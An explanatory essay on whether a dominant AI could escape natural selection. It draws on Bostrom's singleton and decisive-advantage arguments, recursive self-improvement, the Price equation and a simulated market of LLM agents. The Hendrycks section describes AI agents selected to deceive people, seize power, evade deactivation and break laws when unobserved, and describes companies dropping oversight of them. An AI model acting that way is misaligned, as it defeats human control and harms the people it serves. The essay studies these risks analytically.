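# Self-directed evolution of a dominant agent: escape from natural selection and Bostrom's case for recursive self-improvement

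## What is being claimed, and what does a reader need to know first?

Self-directed evolution is change that an agent makes to itself by its own criteria. The idea attracts most interest when the agent has no competitors who could take advantage of a poor choice. Most businesses do have such competitors. If a haulage firm pays its drivers well above the going rate because its owners think that is decent, a rival can pay less, charge less and take its customers. The owners must then cut costs or close, whatever their reasons for paying well. But if a single agent ran all haulage and could stop anyone from starting another service, it could pay what it liked, run its lorries half empty or spend a tenth of its income on astronomy. It would be poorer as a result, but nobody would replace it.

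The hypothesis extends the case of the unchallenged haulier to an AI system that has no rivals anywhere and can redesign itself. Such a system could make itself slower, more cautious or less interested in growth and still survive. Its goals would then determine what it became, whereas the development of living things depends on what leaves descendants. People often combine this claim with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an AI able to improve itself could do so fast enough to outpace every rival. Evidence for one claim is seldom evidence for the other, because the first concerns how evolution works and the second concerns how AI research works.

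### Natural selection without organisms

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because variants with different heritable traits leave different numbers of descendants or copies. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known short statement of what it requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

- **Variation.** Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
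- **Differing fitness.** Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
- **Heredity.** Parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

The population will change as long as the three conditions hold. Fitness here means the expected number of descendants or copies a variant leaves in a given environment, and selection pressure is how much a trait raises or lowers that number.

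The list doesn't mention genes, and Lewontin pointed out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission. He also pointed out that the conditions apply to molecules and whole populations as well as to organisms. One of his examples comes from the biologist Sol Spiegelman, whose group placed a strand of RNA in a mixture of its chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutant strands. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, so the mutant spread. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, and the mutant had no advantage. A trait's fitness thus depends on its bearer's environment, and the argument about dominant agents is largely about a change in environment.

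Businesses are a less clear case of natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can meet Lewontin's conditions: products vary, new ones descend from older designs, and buyers decide which lines continue. But they consider it a marginal case because companies borrow freely from one another and designers plan ahead. It is also odd to speak of a firm's offspring. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) offers a way around that problem by treating Lewontin's conditions as one instance of a wider process, in which variants persist to different degrees and the rate of variation stays within bounds. On that account, a firm might undergo selection simply by outlasting others.

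Lewontin argued that selection does not require competition for scarce resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, that strain will make up a growing share of the population. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, draws a related distinction between two ways of being outcompeted. A type may lose its resources and die out, like the generous haulage firm, or it may survive indefinitely as a shrinking fraction of the whole, like the slower bacteria. Abundance would therefore not free an agent from selection. If a lone agent escapes, it is because no other variants exist whose numbers could grow relative to its own.

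### Singletons, dominant agents and self-improvement

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify, as could a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. A singleton may contain many agents with conflicting aims.

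A dominant agent is a single agent, here usually an AI system, that no rival can displace. It is one possible form of singleton. A world republic is another, but it decides through votes and bargains among people who disagree, so it is a stretch to say that it redesigns itself to suit its goals. That description fits a single AI system better, although whether a very large one would stay a single agent is a separate question.

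Self-directed change includes changes an agent makes to itself or to its successors. In *Self-Directed Evolution*, the writer Tim Tyler says intelligence can enter an evolutionary process both in producing variants and in choosing which of them persist. Animals already make some of these choices, for instance when females choose among displaying males. An agent in full control of its own evolution would produce the variants as well as choose among them.

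Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model the contrast mathematically in a population whose environment has just changed. Under what they call Darwinian evolution, each individual's inherited behaviour is fixed, and the population adapts only as well-suited individuals become more common. This can take arbitrarily long if those individuals are rare at the start. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals choose how many variants of themselves to produce, test them, keep the best for further learning and pass on what they gain. Agent-directed evolution is faster when learning works well enough. But if agents test their variants against the wrong target, trying more of them leads to the wrong behaviour sooner.

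Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it, or its successors, better at producing further improvements. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system in which AI agents modify their own code, evaluate the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. If such a process accelerated until it produced capabilities far beyond human ones, it would be an intelligence explosion. Self-directed change also includes an agent deliberately giving up an ability or choosing to stop growing. Freedom from competition would make the most difference in these cases.

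Self-direction alone does not remove selection. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a world in which many AI systems design their own successors. It predicts a form of evolution in which the traits of later systems depend partly on which earlier systems succeeded in designing and spreading descendants. Humans would at first control the outcome by deciding which systems receive computing resources. Much like the haulage firm, a self-designing AI in that world could redesign itself however it liked, but its lineage would dwindle if the new design attracted fewer resources.

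### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the joined argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection needs variants that compete, at least in the sense that some can leave more copies than others.
2. An AI that improves itself could improve very fast.
3. That speed could give it a lasting lead over all rivals.
4. If an agent has no rivals, nobody displaces it for choosing changes that make it less competitive.
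5. The agent's further change therefore follows its own goals, if it can keep them.

Premise 1 is qualified because Lewontin's bacteria would be a counterexample if "compete" meant "fight over scarce resources". Premise 4 covers only displacement. An agent with no rivals could still ruin itself through a bad redesign. It could also fail to withstand its surroundings, much as a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, an example Lewontin repeats from Darwin.

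The proviso in premise 5 concerns goal preservation, which means that an agent keeps its final goals while it changes its abilities, beliefs or code. The opposite is value drift, a change in goals over time that the agent would not have approved of beforehand. An agent whose goals drifted at every redesign would still have no competitors, but its original goals would not determine what it eventually became.

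Premises 1 and 4 come from Bostrom's 2004 paper. It argues that a local power can control evolution inside its own borders and still lose to other powers that put productivity first, so selection returns as competition between powers. A singleton has no outside competitors, so there is no higher level at which selection could act on it.

Premises 2 and 3 come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes a model of how quickly a machine's intelligence might grow. Bostrom calls the lead in premise 3 a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) writes that a project gains such an advantage if it is far enough ahead of its competitors, and that faster growth widens the gap. If growth accelerates, a project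 that started only slightly later could still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Premise 5 comes from combining the two texts, and the whole argument is a reconstruction. The 2004 paper is about whether humanity can steer away from futures in which competition eliminates what people value. Bostrom includes self-enhancing AI there in a list of sudden catastrophes that he sets aside, and a superintelligent machine is one of several forms that a singleton might take. The 2014 book is mostly about how an AI might gain control and how people might prevent harm from it, and it discusses evolution in a chapter on worlds with many powers. The 2005 note comes closest to connecting the two arguments. Bostrom writes there that a singleton is a plausible outcome if one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, since it could use that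 lead to stop others from catching up. Even so, an objection to the combined argument may not refute either of Bostrom's own arguments.

### How the premises can fail separately

An AI could improve very fast without dominating anything. If several developers had systems that improved at similar rates, each would stay under pressure from the others. Grace describes a less obvious possibility, in which all the copies of one AI are together far more capable than the rest of humanity but don't amount to a power in the world, because different people and organisations control different copies, as usually happens with a new technology. Premise 2 would then be true and premise 3 false, and selection among the AI systems might go faster than before.

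Dominance could also arrive slowly. Tyler expects gradual unification to produce a single planet-wide agent "in charge of the direction of evolution". Cells combined into animals and insects into colonies, and Tyler thinks globalisation will lead to a world government that takes over much of the biosphere's development. This extrapolates from a few large trends and is rather weak as a forecast, but it shows that premises 4 and 5 can be stated without assuming anything about the speed of AI progress.

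In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi identifies three conditions that could each stop competitive pressure from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. The third would let local authorities make their own choices regardless of what their competitors did. No one would dominate, but rivals would be unable to conquer them. Whether this is a full escape from selection depends on which of Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted" is meant, since a well-defended power could keep everything it owns and still shrink as a share of the total.

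Finally, an agent might dominate, keep its goals and behave much as if it were still competing. Tyler guesses that a planet-wide agent would have roughly the same aims as the evolved systems that came before it and would keep using resources to expand, though it seems possible to build systems with other drives. If that guess is right, the end of selection would make little visible difference, because earlier competition would have produced the agent's goals. Boudry and Friederich lean towards the opposite view. They see no reason why superintelligent AIs would submit to blind selection when they could plan their own development, though they call recursive self-modification speculative and poorly understood. The disagreement is about where the agent's goals come from, and neither view has much evidence to support it.

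### Early history

Parts of the argument are older than computers. In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, and predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. A century later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", in a passage quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Lo and Zhao recount that by 1991 Farmer and Belin had suggested that artificial organisms might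 one day take over the direction of their own evolution from people. Bostrom circulated a draft of *The Future of Human Evolution* in May 2001 and published it in an edited collection in 2004. In it, he made control over evolution conditional on the absence of outside competitors.

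## Why did Bostrom argue that only a singleton could control evolution?

*The Future of Human Evolution* begins with an attack on what Bostrom calls the "Panglossian view", the belief that evolution, which turned simple replicators into creatures with language and reason, will keep improving things. On this view, the recent gains in lifespan, knowledge and wealth are more evidence of a trend that people can trust.

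One problem is that life's long record of success on Earth is, on its own, poor evidence about the odds of that success. Observers would find the same record whether success had been likely or a fluke. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before any creature could wonder about its origins. Observers on the remaining planets would still all find a long record of success, as people on Earth do.

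The paper is mostly about a different weakness in the optimist's case. Even if the rise of intelligent life was close to inevitable, the traits people value may have been useful only under past conditions. Bostrom argues that nobody has good reason to rule out the disappearance of those traits, though he doesn't predict it, and he describes two ways it could happen.

### The Mindless Outsourcers and All-Work-And-No-Fun

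In Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario, people learn to scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program, called an upload, which can copy itself. Engineers later learn to separate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload that needs its accounts done then has no reason to know arithmetic, because it can rent a specialist module. The same goes for language and eventually for personal decisions. Some uploads would still do these things themselves, but they would be outcompeted because they were less efficient. The result could be a very sophisticated economy with no conscious beings to benefit from it.

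Bostrom thinks a mind on silicon could matter as much as one made of neurons, so he does not object to machines as such. He also accepts that the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind, for instance if a mathematics module worked well only with a language module built to match it. But human minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurology, and uploads would not have those limits.

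In the less extreme All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, the workers stay conscious, but the fittest do nothing except dull, repetitive labour. Humour, art, friendship and sport helped human ancestors to survive and reproduce, or at least did them no great harm, but in a different economy these activities might only take time away from work.

The Mindless Outsourcers scenario depends on consciousness being a disadvantage, or at least unnecessary, for a productive mind. People disputed this on the mailing list where Bostrom announced the finished paper. Jeff Medina argued that a mind gains nothing by losing experience, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, replied that human subjectivity comes with biases and poor insight into one's own workings, and that a design without them would do more with the same computing power. Wilson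 seems right about the biases, but the argument doesn't settle whether the better design would be conscious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, called it an open question whether any intelligent agent that can model and reflect on itself is conscious. If every such agent is conscious, competition could not remove consciousness without also removing abilities that competitors need.

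### Why people do not already live like this

Bostrom attributes the leisure in rich countries, which might seem to count against both scenarios, to an evolutionary disequilibrium. Human inclinations evolved in other surroundings and do not maximise fitness today. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Couples in developed countries often have far fewer children than they could support. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and it has risen for so long partly because people reproduce slowly and have little wish to reproduce faster.

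Neither the cultural nor the biological restraint on population growth has to last. A culture can already spread through large families. Bostrom cites research finding that the Hutterites, an Anabaptist group that opposes birth control, averaged nine children per woman. Uploads would remove the biological restraint, because a copy needs no childhood and a population of uploads could double in days or less. No economy could grow that fast for long. Unless someone limited copying, average income would fall until uploads could seldom afford to make another copy, which is roughly what the economist Thomas Malthus feared for the working class. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes a version of this worry in which AI systems lose whatever values people gave them and all become the same kind of power maximiser, and he questions whether Malthusian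 competition has that effect.

Extravagant display might preserve some of what people care about. A peacock's tail is a reliable signal because a weak bird can't grow one, and jokes and poetry may partly come from the same mechanism. Bostrom doubts that display would help much in future. Much of it serves sexual selection, and uploads would copy themselves without sex. Auditors might also inspect minds directly instead of relying on display, much as lenders today trust bank statements more than expensive watches. Some displays are also pure waste, such as the potlatch ceremonies at which rival Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

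### Preventing variants or changing what is fit

Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and hobbyist interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. If fitter agents outcompeted them, he would consider it a disaster whether they died out or survived as a shrinking fraction of the whole, because the fitter agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. The economist Robin Hanson is less troubled by survival as a shrinking fraction. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he writes that people may choose to pursue the values they have instead of trying to win the evolutionary game, as long as they accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining share of future behaviour.

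For those who don't accept it, Bostrom sees two possible remedies. One is to prevent the fitter, non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Advanced technology would make this easier than it is for living things. Error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes extremely rare, and an upload could check that a copy matched the original before running it.

But copying mistakes are only one source of new variants. Modules from different minds could behave unexpectedly when combined. An agent might also acquire new preferences as it grew up, learned, enhanced itself or met new ideas. To prevent all this, a society might have to ban experiments and freeze its institutions, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. Even preventing every new variant would not be enough, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves without limit or give up leisure for an advantage, and Bostrom sees no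 practical and ethical way to remove them from the starting population. He therefore gives prevention only a supporting role, for example in laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

The other remedy is to change the fitness function, the relation between an agent's traits and its fitness. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already shape that relation. If the law requires every haulage firm to pay its drivers well, a generous firm is no longer at a disadvantage, so its fitness rises even though its traits haven't changed.

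### Selection one level up

The wage law applies only within the country that passed it. Suppose haulage now costs more there than in a neighbouring country, which invests what it saves and grows faster. The law has then removed a selection pressure on firms but created one on countries.

Bostrom makes the same argument about any local power that tries to control its own evolution. Such a power can favour eudaemonic agents within its own population, but this makes it less productive, because other kinds of agent are more productive in the scenarios that worry him. Powers that care only about productivity will then outperform it. Over time it must become marginal, die out or abandon its policy, so selection returns as competition between powers.

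Small differences are enough if they last. Let two powers start with equal wealth, one growing at 5% a year and the other, which spends more on what it values, at 4%. After *t* years the slower power's share of the total is

1.04^*t* / (1.04^*t* + 1.05^*t*).

The slower power's share of total wealth would be about 28% after 100 years, 13% after 200 and 0.8% after 500, even though its own wealth would have multiplied about 330 million times over those 500 years.

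Uploads and AI systems might not need five centuries. If the same growth took place each week instead of each year, 500 rounds would take less than ten years. The loss could also come early, because a power that foresees its own decline may cut back on eudaemonic activities before any rival has overtaken it. In the example, it might give them up after ten years, when it still held nearly 48% of the total. Competition would then have eliminated the policy without any conquest, while the two powers were still similar in size.

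A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could grow at 4% a year, or at 1%, and still remain in full control. Selection would continue among the agents inside it, but the singleton could decide which traits succeeded.

Bostrom suggests several ways to do this. A ban on outsourcing mental functions would be simple but inefficient, because outsourcing would be the best way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Agents would then outsource where the gains were largest, and the singleton could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive. It might still ban the creation of the most dangerous types of agent. Other non-eudaemonic agents could be useful. Robots that own property but feel nothing, for example, might reduce the eudaemonic agents' share of the economy but enlarge the economy so much that the eudaemonic agents ended up with more.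 The singleton would also need to stop internal changes from eventually overturning its constitution.

### A conditional conclusion about populations

Bostrom argues that if uncontrolled evolution would destroy what people value, only a singleton could prevent it. He says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution would do this. He also treats whether to promote a singleton now as a separate question, since a singleton could bring dangers of its own.

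The paper is mainly about populations of humans and uploads, and its reasoning only partly applies to a single AI that redesigns itself. One of Bostrom's objections to prevention would not apply, because a lone AI would not start out with a population in which some members already preferred endless copying. His other objection would still apply, because learning and redesign could change the AI in ways it had not foreseen. If the AI made many copies of itself or built other agents to work for it, it would then have an internal population to govern.

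### Does a small growth penalty matter?

In the two-power example, the slower power never loses anything it owns. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that strict property rights might confine the eudaemonic agents' losses to resources they did not own to begin with. He doubts enforcement would be so strict. A much stronger party could seize property in a coup or a series of small thefts, or influence governments to pass laws in its favour. Property rights also would not protect resources that nobody owns yet, which the more efficient agents would reach first.

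Unequal growth is therefore enough to reduce a power's share, but destroying the power takes something more, such as theft or conquest. Bostrom's conclusion that a local power with eudaemonic policies would "ensure its own eventual demise" goes too far if the power's property is secure. Even a falling share is not always a loss by Bostrom's standard, which is the total quantity of resources that eudaemonic agents hold. The slower power may be no worse off if the faster one creates new wealth, but it is worse off if the faster one takes land, energy or matter that it would otherwise have had.

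A smaller penalty takes much longer to matter. A power growing at 4.9% against a rival's 5% would still have 38% of the total after 500 years and would take about 4,800 years to fall below 1%. A head start can also offset a penalty for a while. A power that began twice as rich and grew at 4% would stay ahead of its 5% rival for 72 years. Sebastian Hagen argued similarly on the mailing list that two civilisations would probably reach superintelligence at very different times, so the earlier one could tolerate some inefficiency. Wilson answered that the competition is between agents within one civilisation, where such a large head start is harder to assume.

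A patient power might avoid the penalty. Carlsmith discusses the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term from an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this assumption, agents with good values can do whatever their competitors do to acquire resources and differ only in how they use them in the end. The slower power in the example would grow at 5% like its rival, keep half of the total and start spending once the race was over. That doesn't suit a power that wants people to enjoy friendship, parenting and sport during the five centuries of the race. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail in other ways, for instance because a good agent refuses to lie or steal, has vulnerable humans to protect, or uses resources to prevent value drift when a careless rival wouldn't.

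Bostrom has two further doubts about leaving the matter to individual choice, which would remain even if property were perfectly safe. First, eudaemonic agents might change their preferences or have offspring with different ones, and their numbers would fall unless at least as many agents changed in the other direction. He suggests that "safety pacts" might protect against this by letting trusted agents reverse changes that the original agent would not have approved of. Second, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may all want it to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one person's contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so eudaemonic life could disappear.

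### Would treaties or permanent alliances do instead?

If both powers in the example would rather live more slowly, they could agree to grow at 4% and keep half each. Carlsmith distinguishes such cases, where competition makes everyone worse off than some available alternative, from cases where certain values are themselves a handicap. Agreements can help when all parties want to escape the race, but not against agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which Carlsmith calls "locusts", because nobody can offer them anything in exchange for slowing down. Others would have to prevent locusts from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith finds the control this would take frightening, though probably necessary to some degree for the best futures.

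Bostrom points out that in a war, intelligent agents can choose their allies. Ecologists would expect the less efficient of two kinds of organism fighting over one niche to die out, but he sees no reason for eudaemonic agents to be all on one side and their opponents all on the other. Advanced agents might even be able to prove that they had committed themselves permanently, using technologies for scanning minds and controlling motivation. Some eudaemonic agents could then make a good bargain with the coalition that went on to win, and they would be safe for good because nobody in the coalition could change sides afterwards.

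A permanent alliance might also be able to control evolution, but Bostrom argues that once it had defeated its rivals, it would itself be a kind of singleton, since it could enforce basic laws on its members and would face no outside rivals. Creating a singleton without first fighting a war would be safer and take fewer resources.

This answer relies on a broad definition of "singleton". In the 2005 note, Bostrom includes a world in which all advanced cultures independently come to hold the same basic values or goals. With a definition this broad, most arrangements that permanently ended competition between powers would qualify, and the claim that only a singleton can control evolution comes close to being true by definition. The claim still rules out some approaches, such as a policy that one power adopts alone or a treaty that leaves out a serious competitor. A lasting treaty on one practice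 is harder to classify. For example, a worldwide limit on copying uploads might remove most of the dangerous selection pressure without the central control of taxation or territory that Bostrom's definition requires. The argument shows a need for coordination among all serious competitors, and a single AI is only one way to get it.

### Values that are harder to pass on

Wei Dai, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on the 2004 paper, later gave another reason to expect competition to change the values held in the future. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Dai (2013) argued that only a singleton could prevent that change if an intelligence explosion turned out not to be easy.

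Dai's reason is that some values are easier to transmit than others. Someone who wants to fill the universe with one simple form of pleasure may feel ready to give that goal to a new AI system at once. Someone with complicated and partly unclear values must first find out how to keep the system faithful to them, and so waits at each advance in AI while the first person goes ahead. People who care mainly about short-term rewards, such as academic fame, also have little reason to wait. AI systems are easy to copy, so even a short delay could let uncontrolled systems take over much of the economy. The cautious might keep all their property on Earth and still receive a shrinking share of the world's new wealth. Dai calls the outcome value drift, meaning a change in the mix of values across humanity, which can happen even if no individual's values change.

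In the same discussion, Christiano replied that value drift and the absence of a singleton were mostly separate problems. He thought the difficulty was faithfully transmitting values that are hard to specify. He agreed that a singleton could help by blocking a dangerous technology, as it could with any technological risk, but thought this was far from showing that nothing else would work.

Their disagreement is largely about whether the delay recurs. If researchers found a general way to give AI systems complicated goals, the cautious would be delayed once and then grow as fast as everyone else. A power that began with half of all wealth and lost a fifth of its holdings to that one delay would still have 44% of the total, however long the race went on. Dai expected each new AI architecture to require new safety work, and a delay that recurs with every advance compounds just as the gap between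 4% and 5% does.

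## When does natural selection act on AI systems, and when does it stop?

In the future that Dai feared, the mix of values changes because some AI systems multiply faster than others. A population can also change because its members produce offspring that differ from themselves. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates these two causes of change, so we can use it to define fairly exactly what it means for an agent to have escaped selection.

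### The Price equation

Let *z* be any measurable trait, such as the amount of risk an AI system takes. Let *f* be a variant's fitness and *F* the mean fitness of the population. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris, in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of the equation for change from one generation to the next:

change in the mean of *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + E(Δ*z*).

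Cov, the selection term, is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together across a population. It is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. E(Δ*z*), the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. This difference comes largely from mutation in living things, but could come from deliberate redesign in AI systems.

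Suppose that 60% of a population of AI systems has a trait value of 10 and a fitness of 1, while the other 40% has a trait value of 20 and a fitness of 1.5. The mean trait value is 14 and the mean fitness is 1.2. After one round of copying, the lower group's share falls to 0.6 × 1/1.2, or 50%. Now suppose that every parent also redesigns its offspring to have a trait value 2 points higher than its own.

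| Stage | Lower group | Higher group | Mean trait value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% at 10 | 40% at 20 | 14 |
| After selection | 50% at 10 | 50% at 20 | 15 |
| After redesign | 50% at 12 | 50% at 22 | 17 |

Selection raises the mean by 1 point and redesign raises it by 2. The two can also have opposite effects. If parents made their offspring score 2 points lower, the mean would fall to 13 even though selection favoured high scores.

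With a single agent, the selection term is zero, because it is a covariance across the members of a population and there is only one member. All further change therefore comes from redesign. But the equation doesn't distinguish wise redesign from random or harmful redesign. The selection term is zero whether the agent improves itself by careful experiment or slowly corrupts its own code. The equation thus supports only part of premise 5. It shows that the lone agent's development doesn't come from selection, but not that it follows the agent's goals.

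Selection depends less on the number of agents than on the differences between them. A million identical copies of one system also have a selection term of zero, whereas two systems are enough for selection if one spreads faster. When the trait is fitness itself and offspring are exactly as fit as their parents, mean fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem. It implies that mean fitness stays the same when all agents are equally fit. In the example, the variance is 0.06 and the mean is 1.2, so mean fitness rises by 0.05 to 1.25.

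Selection can also act on variants that persist without reproducing, as the simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* illustrate. But it still requires a population of variants. An agent with no other variants alongside it does not meet this requirement, however long it lasts, unless its own parts count as a population.

### Selection among competing AI systems

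Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection and that selection will then favour selfish systems. Companies and armed forces will use many different AI agents, some of which will spread more than others. New versions will resemble old ones because developers modify existing systems, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals. Exact copying is unnecessary, since the Price equation requires only some similarity between successive versions.

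Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. The behaviour need not be intentional. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions, whatever the lions want.

Natural selection could act on AI agents through competition between companies. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught, the two agents will behave alike on most days. But when an undetected offence would pay, only the competitor's agent can commit it, so that agent earns slightly more over time and other companies copy it. Competition also gives companies a reason to stop checking their agents' decisions, because checking is slow and costs money. Hendrycks expects the same process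 to favour agents that deceive people, gather power and avoid deactivation. A generation of AI agents might take minutes, compared with decades for humans, so these traits would have plenty of time to build up.

The agent with the weaker rule has more options, but they don't always make it more successful. Customers may prefer a supplier they know won't cheat, and a large enough fine can cancel the gains from many small offences. People's dependence on each other also helps keep their selfishness in check. Hendrycks replies that AI agents might eventually not need humans to reach their goals. That seems right for agents far more capable than people, though such agents might still depend on each other.

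Hendrycks concedes that natural selection depends on competition and that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could thwart it. This is close to Bostrom's view that a singleton could control evolution. Hendrycks disagrees with the dominant-agent hypothesis mainly about what will happen. He thinks one AI is unlikely to go almost overnight from incompetence to control of the world. He thinks useful agents will more probably spread gradually, and that buyers will want different agents for different jobs. The paper describes a future in which one company's algorithm dominates the field and the company's trustworthy researchers determine what most advanced AI is like, but Hendrycks calls that story highly improbable.

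### A market with selection and one without

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this argument in a small experiment. In populations of twenty, AI agents answered arithmetic questions over 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, with some variation, and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent.

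Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that wrote 310 tokens per question, about the average at the start, would go bankrupt in the fifth round. The agents did not know these rules, had no memory, and received no feedback.

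Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that penalized mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, average answer length fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. This market did not reward wrong answers, but the model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also selected against correct ones. The surviving prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator".

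Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without selection, in which they chose both the two agents to remove each round and the parents at random. Chance can still favour some variants in a given round, but the selection term is zero on average. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over only ten runs, so it may have been luck. Alternatively, the model may tend to add detail when it rewrites a prompt, and detailed prompts may lead to better arithmetic. If so, the transmission term was positive throughout. Rewriting would then account for perhaps half of the gain in the market that punished mistakes, and selection for short answers would have overcome an opposite effect from rewriting.

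The experiment gives some support to Hendrycks, since it produced an undesirable trait that no agent had aimed at. But it provides little evidence about deception or the pursuit of power, because the agents never interacted and did only arithmetic. The results also depended heavily on what the market paid for. The same model and rewriting method produced careful agents in one market and useless ones in another.

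### Selection by breeders

In their reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would probably become selfish if they competed blindly for survival over many generations, but they deny that developing AI for a market is such a process. In their view, Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions are broad enough to include dog breeding, but the prediction of selfishness depends on blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners for a purpose.

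Breeders often kill dogs that attack people, or prevent them from breeding. Aggression is heritable and affects how many offspring a dog leaves, so Lewontin's conditions hold, yet many breeds have become gentle and obedient. In the Price equation, the covariance between aggression and fitness is negative for these dogs but positive for lions that gain by killing cubs, so knowing that selection is at work isn't enough to determine its sign.

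Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich classify current AI systems as domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Systems that copied themselves without supervision would "go feral", and if the copies also varied, blind selection could begin. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army could control the reproduction of AI systems and breed them to be lethal.

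Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space to describe cases between blind selection and full control. Each dimension of the space is one way a population can resemble a textbook case of natural selection, such as how faithfully parents transmit their traits or how much success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Populations near one corner evolve much as Darwin described. Others meet the minimal conditions for natural selection only weakly, or fail one of them. Most computer viruses, for instance, copy themselves but have no source of variation.

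AI development is some distance from the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, partly because companies borrow from one another. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, while organisms mostly change by small steps. Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important factor. Designers can direct which variants arise, and buyers or regulators can direct which ones survive. The choice of survivors matters more, because a breeder who consistently keeps the tamest animals will produce tame ones even if variation is random.

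Boudry and Friederich's main example of competition making a technology safer is aviation. Airlines compete for passengers, who want safe flights, and regulators investigate accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The example refutes the idea that competition always erodes safety. It is less reassuring about AI, because plane crashes are public and passengers know what they want to avoid. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in far more ways than an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, and that its designers understand its workings less well.

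They answer the worry about poor understanding with the history of farming. People bred crops and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although some experiments went wrong and produced poisonous potatoes. So people can direct selection without understanding the mechanism, but less reliably, as the market that charged for tokens illustrates. A breeder who selects for one trait also changes the traits linked to it.

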